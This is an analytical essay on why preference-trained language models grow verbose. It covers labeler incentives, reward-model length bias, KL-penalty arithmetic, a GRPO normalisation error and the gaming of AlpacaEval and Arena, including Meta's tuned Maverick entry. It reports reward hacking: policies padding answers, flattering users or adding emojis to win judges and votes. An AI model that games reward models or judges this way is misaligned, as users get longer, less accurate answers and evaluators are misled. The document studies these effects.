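A developer that responds by rewarding labelers for whatever it can measure can make things worse, according to a well-known argument in economics. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied an employer whose worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to drill the class for the test and spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

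A labeler has a similar choice between finishing more comparisons, which the developer can count, and checking claims, which it can't. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people on a fixed wage still do some work, because some effort isn't unpleasant. If a minute of checking is no more tiresome than a minute of finishing comparisons, a labeler on a fixed wage has no reason to check less than the instructions require. But if the labeler also earns even a small payment for each finished comparison, every minute of checking costs them money.

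Their result also shows how large the payment for the measured task should be. With one measured and one unmeasured task, and pay that rises in a straight line with the measure, the best rate is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - kB_2}{1 + r\sigma^2 c}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The worker gives up $k$ units of unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort. In the denominator, $r$ is the worker's dislike of risk, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure, and $c$ reflects how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. A noisier measure or a more cautious worker makes the denominator larger and the best rate closer to zero, but only the numerator can change the rate's sign.

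Suppose, using made-up values, that a minute of extra speed is worth 1 to the developer, a minute of checking is worth 1.5, and each minute of extra speed reduces checking by 0.8 minutes. The numerator is then 1 − 0.8 × 1.5 = −0.2. The best payment for speed is therefore negative, so the developer should pay its labelers to slow down. If each minute of extra speed reduced checking by only half a minute, the numerator would be 0.25 and a modest payment for speed would make sense.

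A task timer gives labelers much the same incentive as a payment for speed, since running over it puts their work at risk. It also makes $k$ large, because under a 15-minute limit every minute spent on something else leaves less time for checking. Whether Google's timers were a mistake depends on how much the company valued checking, and it may have wanted ratings of tone more than ratings of accuracy. But a developer who wants checked answers can't expect to get them by tightening its existing measures.

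Paying labelers more when they agree with one another, as an alternative to checking answers, can encourage them to choose longer answers. Developers often compare labelers with one another on the theory that careful people should reach similar judgements. But a labeler who earns more by matching the others has to guess which answer they will pick, and if they are all in a hurry, the longer one is a good guess. A labeler who spends ten minutes discovering that the long answer is wrong will disagree with everyone who didn't, and will earn less as a result.

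### Hidden test questions and bonuses

A developer could try to measure how well people check answers. An old survey method is to mix in questions with known answers, called golden questions, and see how each person does on them. This is simple for labeling photographs, because a picture of a cat has a correct label, but harder for preferences, because two careful people can disagree about which answer is better without either being mistaken.

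The model in *How Humans Help LLMs* makes the difficulty precise. Liu and colleagues suppose that a labeler treats a pair carefully with probability $q$ and otherwise flips a coin. Let $p$ be the share of careful people who would choose answer A. The labeler then chooses A with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + q\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If careful people split evenly, $p$ is one half, the second term is zero, and the label carries no information about how hard the labeler tried. If 60% of careful people prefer A, a labeler who is always careful picks it 60% of the time, and one who is careful half the time picks it 55% of the time. A developer would need roughly 400 such questions to tell the two labelers apart with any confidence. If 95% of careful people prefer A, the rates are 95% and 72.5%, and about 16 questions are enough.

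So golden questions should have answers that nearly every careful person agrees on. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, derive this condition and add that golden questions should look like ordinary ones. If labelers can recognise a test question, they can save their effort for it, as Holmström and Milgrom would predict. The team used a reward model to select suitable questions from preference data and tried them on people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The golden questions revealed the labelers' behaviour better than a standard attention check, which tells people to choose a particular option to show that they are reading.

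The developer can then tie pay to the results. In a bonus contract, everyone gets a base payment, and those who pass the test get a fixed sum on top. In a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the quality the developer observes. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal in which the developer can see exactly how much effort each labeler makes. With $n$ monitored labels, the developer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the bonus contract and to $1/n$ under the linear one. Going from 10 monitored labels to 1,000 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 17 with a bonus and 100 with linear pay.

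Bonuses perform much better in earlier theory, which assumes that workers choose among a few distinct levels of effort, so the loss shrinks exponentially as monitoring increases. But a real labeler can cut back slightly, by checking four claims instead of five, and a small cut is hard to detect. Linear pay does better partly because it has no pass mark for a labeler to aim just above.

These schemes can make labelers try harder, but they don't fully address the problem of length. The model assumes that a careless labeler chooses between answers at random, which adds noise that averages out over enough labels. Liu and colleagues cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. If all of it were random, a larger dataset would do much to fix it.

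Hurried labelers who favor the longer answer bias the reward model toward length. Suppose 40% of labels come from careful labelers, who pick the longer answer half the time, and 60% come from hurried ones, who pick it 70% of the time. The longer answer then wins 62% of all comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts into a reward advantage of about 0.49 points for length alone. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the estimate of that advantage more precise but wouldn't reduce it.

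Monitoring can also miss a labeler who always picks the longer answer. Liu and colleagues propose self-consistency checks as an alternative to expert review. These checks test whether a labeler's judgements agree with one another, so they soon catch someone who answers at random, but they miss this labeler, whose judgements never conflict. Golden questions can fail too if the longer answer is the better one in most of them, and a reward model with a length bias could easily select such a set.

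A developer can close part of that gap by including golden questions in which the shorter answer is clearly better or the impressive citations are irrelevant. Somebody has to verify those pairs thoroughly first, but a few hundred would help a lot, and verifying them takes far less work than verifying the whole dataset. The harder problem is that golden questions work only where careful people nearly all agree. A labeler might do very well on them and still judge by length when a pair is difficult and would take an hour to check, which is when the developer most needs it checked.

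### Whether cheap AI judges remove the problem

All these costs are for human time, but developers can now buy judgements from AI models instead. In the textbook's chapter on AI feedback, Lambert puts a human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a label from a model such as GPT-4o at less than one cent. At one cent each, the 83,000 comparisons in the example would cost $830. Lambert says new teams often skip human data altogether and rely on AI feedback or a reward model that someone else has trained.

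This makes the label cheaper, but an LLM judge that reads two answers and picks a winner hasn't opened any of the citations. It can draw on its training and reads both answers in full, which gives it an advantage over a tired person with three minutes. But if a claim is too recent or obscure for its training to have covered, the judge is in the same position as the human labeler and can fall back on the same visible features. Earlier experiments found that several LLM judges preferred padded answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have less noise and more bias. The rule understates human bias about length, but its point about AI labels is a good reason to worry about scale, because 83,000 judgements from one model may all lean the same way.

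A developer can also give the judge a search engine and have it check each claim. Suppose checking each of the forty claims in the example requires reading one 2,000-word page. The judge then reads 80,000 words on top of the 1,000 in the answers. If cost rises with the amount of text, the price of a label goes from one cent to about 80 cents, which is still a small fraction of the $22.40 it costs to have a person do the same checks. The developer can also log every page the judge opens, which is much better evidence of effort than it could get from a labeler.

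If an AI judge can check forty claims for less than a dollar, high wages can't be the reason that answers go unchecked. This is a serious objection to the cost explanation, and it gets stronger as models improve. Developers may still be tempted to skip the checks, because a checked label costs about 80 times as much as an unchecked one and both record only which answer won. They have to decide whether to pay the difference before they know how much the checks will matter. The judge may also misunderstand a page it opens, and for some questions, such as whether advice suits the person who asked for it, no page has the answer.

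Cost also doesn't fully explain how people judge answers. Unpaid leaderboard voters have no timer or queue, although checking still takes their own time. Nor does cost explain why a developer would fail to measure how biased its judges are. To do that, it needs a modest set of pairs that people have checked thoroughly, which it can compare with the verdicts of its labelers or LLM judge. In the example, 300 such pairs would cost about $6,700 at $16 an hour, or $168,000 if attorneys did the work at $400 an hour. Both sums are well below the price of a $500,000 contract for labels that nobody checked in full.

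## The view that training enlarges small preferences

Answers can become much longer in training even when the labelers' preference for length might look too small to worry a developer who measured it. In the WebGPT comparisons, labelers chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, slightly more often than chance. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on those comparisons and then used it to train a policy, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

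On this view, labelers have a modest preference for longer responses, and training turns it into a large one. The reward model may reward length more than the labelers did, and reinforcement learning may then lead the policy to write much longer responses than any labeler wanted. If so, buying more careful labels helps less than it would under the cost explanation, because training will still enlarge whatever bias remains in them.

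### The experiments of 2023

Singhal and colleagues trained on three kinds of preference data. In the WebGPT data, people had compared answers. In the Stack Exchange data, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a set of conversations, a language model wrote both answers, and the preferred one was the one written from the more favourable prompt, without anyone comparing the two.

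| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, the team grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards before and after training within each bin, where length could hardly differ. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain in reward remained. Stack Exchange is the exception, probably because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

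The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of OpenAI models preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The gap was just as small in the other two settings.

Length alone doesn't explain the panel's choices. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT, about half as many as the ordinary policy. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty contributed to the length-only policy's success, because repetitive text is unlikely under the starting model, so the easiest way to write more was to add description. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. The experiment is therefore better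 evidence that the learned reward captured little beyond length than that longer answers always win.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is evidence against the idea that PPO makes answers longer whatever the reward. The team trained a reward model for harmlessness, where a short refusal is often the safest answer, and its scores fell slightly as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3). PPO on that reward didn't lengthen answers. In the other settings, various changes to PPO reduced the growth in length but never removed it, and the team named the reward model as the main source.

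Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, plotted reward against length for 4,000 answers written before reinforcement learning, and the longer ones tended to score higher. They call the correlation strong, but for three reward models they report coefficients of only about 0.18, 0.28 and 0.39 on evaluation data. Training with the most weakly correlated reward model lengthened answers the most, by 34%, while training with the most strongly correlated one lengthened them by 2%. A developer therefore can't tell from the correlation alone how much longer training will make answers.

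### How length gets credit for content

A reward model can acquire a length bias even from labelers who have none. Suppose labelers care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate answer 90% of the time. In 60% of pairs the more accurate answer is also the longer one, perhaps because a model that knows more has more to say. The longer answer then wins

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 58\%$$

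of comparisons, although nobody gave length a thought. (Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found the same share, 58%, in the real preference data that they used for testing.)

Length and accuracy are confounded because they rise together, so the reward model can attribute to length a preference that was due to accuracy. How much it does this depends on how well it can recognise accuracy from the text. The table gives the best-fitting scores for the invented labelers, assuming that the reward model's mistakes about accuracy are unrelated to length.

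| How often the reward model recognises the more accurate answer | Extra reward for being longer |
|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0.32 |
| 75% | 0.29 |
| 95% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0 |

A reward model that judges accuracy correctly three times in four still gives length nearly as much weight as one that can only guess. Using length improves the model's predictions as long as length carries information about accuracy that the model can't detect directly. Relying on length becomes a problem when the policy learns to add words without adding accuracy, as in the earlier padding example.

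More data of the same kind wouldn't help here either. The causal diagram in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also includes a direct path from length to the label, for labelers who really do favour long answers. Confounding and a direct preference for length can both produce the same 58%, but better labelers would fix only the direct preference. Confounding calls for a reward model that is better at detecting accuracy, or for data in which length and accuracy aren't correlated.

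Singhal and colleagues found signs of this shortcut by tracking how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair. Its confidence on most pairs stayed near zero, which suggests that it couldn't learn much from them. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, the preferred answer was the longer one. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always picked the longer answer. A larger reward model was only slightly more accurate.

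### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers can isolate the effect of length by changing how long an answer is and nothing else. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used this approach for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For length, they asked GPT-4o to make an answer longer without changing anything else, then to shorten the result again. They compared the lengthened version with the re-shortened one instead of the original. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both, any quirks of its rewriting should affect them about equally.

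The team tested four reward models on 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgements on each pair. The reward models preferred the lengthened answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

For list formatting, by contrast, the reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people did so at about the same rate. The models' preference for lists may still be a flaw, but they did not exaggerate the human preference.

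The result for length is hard to explain with the simplest version of this view, because enlarging a preference can't turn a dislike of length into a preference for it. The reward models also don't seem to have learned to favor length directly from their labels. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from their training data, length was related to the preferred answer in much the same way as in the experiment. Confounding can explain this kind of reversal. If longer answers in the data tended to have better content, the models could learn to reward length even though labelers disliked the extra words themselves.

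It is less clear how far the 33.7% applies to paid labeling. The participants, recruited through Prolific, had three or four minutes for a short task and had to justify each choice in writing, so they were probably more attentive than a labeler with a queue of tasks. The lengthened answers were also close to pure padding, unlike the detailed answers that Hu and colleagues' human judges preferred.

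Earlier work using the same method of rewriting twice suggests that the usual measurements exaggerate the bias. *RATE* (2024) compares this method with the naive approach of scoring existing long and short answers, which also differ in other ways, and concludes that the naive approach may produce much of the apparent length bias in reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues still found a bias after rewriting twice, but the preference was mild, at 60.1%. The correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues reported probably reflect a good deal of content that happened to come with length.

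### What a few hundred pairs can do

A reward model can also acquire a strong preference from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every answer containing the format they were testing, either bold text or lists. They added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer used the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They then tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in the format.

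| Pairs added | Share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| about 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| about 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| about 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs were enough to make a reward model that had been indifferent to lists prefer them more than 70% of the time.

This result is less alarming than the percentages make it seem. The added pairs were under 1% of the data, but they were the only evidence about lists because the team had deleted every other list. In all of them, the answer with a list won. Ordinary data would also contain thousands of pairs in which the answer without a list won, and these would weaken the effect of the 500. The closest real equivalent is a rare feature, such as an emoji or a link, where a few labelers with the same habit could determine what the reward model learns.

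In the row with no added pairs, the reward model slightly favored bold text even though its preference data contained none. With only 200 test pairs, 57.5% is barely outside what chance would produce. If the preference is real, it must have come from a source other than that data, perhaps the language model the team started with.

### From a 55% preference to 400 extra tokens

Even a reward model that reproduces the labelers' preferences exactly can lead to much longer answers, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(*R*/β). DPO is based on this result.

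Suppose the lengths of the starting model's answers roughly follow a normal distribution, with a mean μ of 300 tokens and a standard deviation σ of 100. Suppose also that the reward rises by *s* = 0.002 for every extra token and that nothing else in the reward is related to length. The trained policy's lengths *L* then have the distribution

$$p(L) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(\frac{sL}{\beta}\right)$$

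Completing the square turns this into

$$p(L) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(L-\mu-s\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is another normal distribution, equally wide, whose mean has moved by *s*σ²/β. With β = 0.05, the shift is

$$\frac{0.002 \times 100^2}{0.05} = 400 \text{ tokens}$$

The average answer is now 700 tokens long. Before training, only about one answer in 30,000 was that long.

Labelers only slightly prefer longer answers. An answer that is 100 tokens longer scores 0.2 points higher, which means it wins 55% of comparisons. But training maximizes reward minus the penalty rather than reproducing that 55%, so answers keep getting longer as long as each extra token adds more reward than penalty. Raising the mean length by 400 tokens adds 0.8 to the reward and 0.4 to the penalty, and beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. With β at 0.05, this increase is twenty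 times the 20 tokens it would be if β were 1.

The same reasoning works for features that an answer either has or lacks. Training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward for having it. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers contain a list, and labelers prefer lists 55% of the time. Then Δ is 0.2 and the odds rise about 55-fold, so 86% of the trained policy's answers contain a list.

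Training greatly enlarged a preference in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They made training pairs in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. On 92.67% of the prompts, all 50 contained the phrase. A model that used the phrase independently in 80% of its answers would produce 50 in a row about once in 70,000 tries. Reinforcement learning did not cause the whole effect, because the team had first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, and it already used the phrase by default before reinforcement learning began.

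The formula also suggests why the correlation between reward and length is a poor predictor of how much length will grow. The shift depends on the square of the standard deviation in lengths, so a starting model with a standard deviation of 200 tokens instead of 100 would shift four times as far under the same reward. The models trained by Shen and colleagues may have differed in this way, but the paper doesn't report their standard deviations.

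Real training departs from the formula in several ways. Zhao and colleagues found that the reward climbs steeply over short answers, levels off for longer ones and sometimes dips for the longest, rather than rising at a constant rate. If the reward in the example stopped rising at 500 tokens, the average answer would settle at 500 instead of 700. Training also usually stops before it reaches the best policy. When Singhal and colleagues tripled β, which by the formula should cut the growth to a third, growth on WebGPT fell from 130 tokens to 20, but on RLCD it hardly changed. Shen and colleagues removed the penalty in a test on summaries, and the average summary grew from 51 tokens to 220. GPT-4 chose the shorter ones 58% of the time.

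How close a policy gets to the formula's answer depends partly on the training method. In offline DPO, the policy learns from one batch of the starting model's answers, ranked by the reward model. In online methods, the policy keeps writing new answers as it changes, and the reward model scores those too. Zhang and colleagues gave both the same number of prompts and the same biased reward model, and the online methods ended with considerably more bold text and lists. One online round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline training on all 60,000. This makes sense if high-scoring answers are rare at first. In the example, an offline batch would almost never include a 700-token answer, while an online policy can reach that length in steps.

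However, a reward for content alone would also lengthen answers if better content takes more words, so growth in length doesn't prove bias. Length that keeps growing after the content has stopped improving would reveal bias.

If more careful labelers halved the bias in the example, the policy would still add 200 tokens. To keep the growth under 20 tokens, answers that are 100 tokens longer would have to win no more than 50.25% of comparisons. Telling 50.25% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 160,000 comparisons between answers that differ in length by 100 tokens, nearly twice the 83,000 that the $500,000 contract in the earlier example would buy. Developers can't realistically buy labels with so little bias, which is one reason they try to subtract length from the score instead.

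### Longer answers without labelers

Answers also got longer in training for mathematics and code, where developers often use a program to check the final answer, so no labeler's preference is involved. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose answers grew throughout training. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of the growth may come from an error in the training formula.

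The formula is part of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used. GRPO has the policy write a group of answers to one question and scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It then subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens.

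Take a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, so that the advantages are +1 and −1:

| Answer | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +1 | +0.005 |
| Right, 800 tokens | +1 | +0.00125 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −1 | −0.00125 |

Training penalizes each token of the short wrong answer four times as much as each token of the long one, so when the policy can't solve a problem, it learns to write longer wrong answers. The effect is reversed for right answers, because training reinforces the short one more strongly.

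Liu and colleagues propose dividing by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length, so that each token gets the same weight however long its answer is. Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. In a comparison on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers got longer under both algorithms as the model improved. They kept growing under GRPO after the improvement had slowed, but levelled off under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the test questions were also substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO.

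The fix doesn't seem to cost accuracy. With Dr. GRPO and 27 hours on eight GPUs, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. It averaged 51.4% over five benchmarks, against 43.0% to 48.0% for three similar models from other groups under the same limit on answer length. (The groups' methods differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the fix.)

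Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, even though the published PPO formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every block of text has the same length and the division is harmless. Singhal and colleagues used one of the five programs, TRL, in 2023. If their version had the same fault, it could have contributed to the growth in answer length that they attributed to reward models. It probably didn't contribute much, because answers didn't get longer when they trained on the harmlessness reward.

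Researchers disagree about how much the fault matters in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports Liu and colleagues, reporting that a simpler training method produced longer answers when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the mechanism but finds that the pushes from right and wrong answers largely balance out in GRPO, so the effect on length isn't very significant. The effect is stronger in GSPO, a later algorithm that reweights whole answers instead of single tokens.

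Liu and colleagues' figures for R1-Zero itself also suggest that the fault explains only part of the growth. On 500 mathematics problems, the model's right answers averaged 4,965 characters, up from 621 for the base model DeepSeek started with. Wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters, up from 1,039. Both grew to about eight times their earlier length, whereas wrong answers should have grown much more than right ones if the division by length were the main cause.

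## The view that competition for rankings keeps the proxies in use

A developer can know that voters overrate long answers and still train a model to write them, because the votes are public and its competitors want them too. A high place on a well-known leaderboard brings publicity, which brings users and investors. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores. A developer that keeps its answers short may lose places to one that doesn't, so developers may keep rewarding length even if they would all prefer a ranking that ignored it.

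Hurried labelers and imperfect training can produce a length bias by accident, but this view holds that developers reward length knowingly. Supporting it requires evidence that developers knew they were rewarding length and did so because of a ranking.

### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval started as a Stanford research group's tool for measuring progress on Alpaca, an instruction-following model, and AlpacaFarm, a simulator for research on learning from feedback (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The model under test answers 805 fixed instructions, and an LLM judge based on GPT-4 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the new answer. The designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length or style, because the people in their data had similar biases.

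That was a defensible choice for a tool meant to predict human judgements, and a team measuring its own progress has little reason to exploit the judge's biases. But AlpacaEval then became a public leaderboard, which gave other developers a reason to do so. Dubois and colleagues write that AI systems could game those biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

Gaming it took one sentence. Dubois and colleagues told models either to be concise or to answer with as much detail as possible, and compared the win rates:

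| Model | Told to be concise | No instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |

Claude 2.1 and the June version of GPT-4 were level when neither was given instructions about detail. A developer who told Claude to be detailed would have moved it almost nine points ahead of GPT-4 without any training.

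It is harder to tell whether developers exploited the bias toward long answers deliberately. When Dubois and colleagues corrected the AlpacaEval scores for length, the June version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, and the biggest falls were among open models that had gone through RLHF. They consider this consistent with developers of open models having exploited the bias, but it is also consistent with developers never having thought about length, since RLHF tends to lengthen answers anyway. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the one with the best AlpacaEval score will often keep a wordy one, so competition can make answers longer even if no developer intends it.

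### Llama 4 Maverick

The evidence of intent is much better for Llama 4 Maverick, a model that Meta released in April 2025. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on Arena, which would have been a remarkable result for a model that anyone could download, but it was not the version that people could download.

Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, describes the Arena version's answers as very long and full of emojis. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labeled training data, shows what happened when someone asked it the time. The model replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, and never answered the question. (A chatbot without a clock can't answer it, but it can admit that in a sentence.)

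In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8, Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena attributed the problem to how Meta had interpreted Arena's policy, and promised to update the policy. It also released the results of more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers, and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to Goedecke, that version ranked 32nd.

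Meta had two versions of one model and showed voters the one it had tuned to please them, which is hard to do without knowing what voters like. Neither of the previous explanations covers this well. The other version ranked 30 places lower, but that gap doesn't measure the effect of length, because the tuned version also used emojis and a chatty tone, and the two may have differed in other ways.

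The episode also complicates the view, because Meta did not release the version that ranked second. If competition for rankings were enough to make a company's products wordy, Meta would have released that version. The Maverick model that developers could download ranked much lower than advertised, but it apparently lacked the emojis.

### Private testing

Meta had tested other unreleased models on voters besides Maverick. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena battles and 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers entered unreleased models under codenames and did not publish the weaker results. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 such models on the site.

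A developer that can pick the best of many scores has an advantage even if all its models are equally good. Suppose it enters 50 identical copies of one model. Each copy's score will be a little too high or too low by luck. In 2026, one of Arena's tables listed a margin of error of ±10 points for a model with 3,375 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points if this is the usual 95% margin. The highest of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, so the developer gains about 11 points without improving the model.

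Arena's reply to the paper gives the same figure, an estimated gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena was disputing a gain of over 100 points, which it says came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. It added that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in after release.

A model with an 11-point advantage wins only 51.6% of votes, but the leading models are so close that this can change its rank considerably. On November 22, 2026, 11 points separated fourth place from tenth in Arena (2026). A developer who wants to announce a high rank on launch day also benefits before the fresh votes arrive.

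Fresh votes remove the luck, but they don't remove an advantage that comes from style, because the new voters have the same tastes as the old ones. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that are equally accurate but differ in length and tone, and that these differences alone give their true scores a standard deviation of 15 points. The best version will on average be about 30 points above the mean, and it will stay there however many people vote. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from real improvement, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. If votes measure usefulness, this is right. If votes partly measure length, private testing works like best-of-N selection with whole models in place of answers, and it selects partly for length. (Arena's style control would take out whatever part of the advantage it manages to measure.)

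Singh and colleagues also looked at who receives Arena's data. Developers can learn from the questions people ask their models and from the votes, so a company whose models appear more often learns more about voters. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Together, the two companies had received slightly more data than the 124 open models combined: 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9%.

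Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's count, so the disagreement is mainly about whether the split is fair. Arena says that it deliberately shows the best models more often because users prefer them, and that the largest companies tend to have several of the best.

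Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training models on mixtures with increasing shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts similar to Arena's, and an LLM judge scores the answers. Arena correctly replied that a test without human votes can't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the increase came from more correct answers and how much came from a style that the judge scores highly.

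Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena. They acknowledge this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its commercial rivals. Cohere also ran private variants for the research. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, and that its testing rules had been public since March 2024.

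The paper's main recommendation was that Arena publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, with three as the suggested limit. Arena did neither. Developers may still test as many variants as the site has room for, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, only publicly released models join the leaderboard. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of anonymously tested models as "preliminary" until enough people had voted on them after release. Readers can now see when a score may partly reflect luck, but a developer can still try 27 styles and release the most popular.

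### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI makes the simpler complaint that the votes themselves are bad. It describes Arena's voters as people who skim for two seconds and click, though it gives no timing data. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the voter could have caught the error with simple arithmetic.

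Taken at face value, a 52% disagreement rate means the voters did no better than chance at predicting Surge's opinion, since voting by coin toss would produce disagreement about half the time, leaving ties aside. Zheng and colleagues found that people usually agree with one another far more often than that. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who judged them or how it handled ties, and any of these could have raised the figure.

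Arena's votes can't be random, because random votes would give all models roughly the same score. In Arena's November 2026 table, the leader was 222 points ahead of Granite 4.1 8B, a small model from IBM, so it would win about 78% of votes between the two. Either many of Surge's 500 votes were close calls, or Arena's voters consistently reward something that Surge's judges don't value. The second possibility is the one that matters here, and a breakdown of the 500 votes by length would have tested it, but Surge hasn't published one.

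Surge also gains if people lose trust in unpaid votes. It sells expert labeling, and in 2026 it launched a rival leaderboard, Antidote, on which specialists grade answers to questions from their own past work and may spend hours on a single response. Its criticism of Arena serves as advertising for both. The claim about cake pans is wrong regardless, but Surge's interest is a reason to put less weight on the 52% figure.

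Like Arena's users, users of Scale AI's leaderboard preferred longer responses. Scale AI, which also sells data labeling, built corrections for style into its ranking from the start, according to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

### Arena in late 2026

Arena began as a university project and is now a company. It announced $150 million in new funding in January 2026, and it earns money by selling evaluations to developers, including those it ranks. It therefore has a reason to keep the largest developers happy, but also to keep its rankings credible, since nobody would pay for an evaluation that readers ignore.

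Arena has also changed which ranking visitors see by default. When Li and colleagues introduced style control in August 2024, it was an alternative to the ordinary ranking. The adjusted ranking is now the default for text, and visitors have to open a separate view to see the unadjusted one. The search leaderboard, which has the most citations to count, was an exception, at least for a time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it went back to the ordinary formula by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there and Arena wanted to study how.

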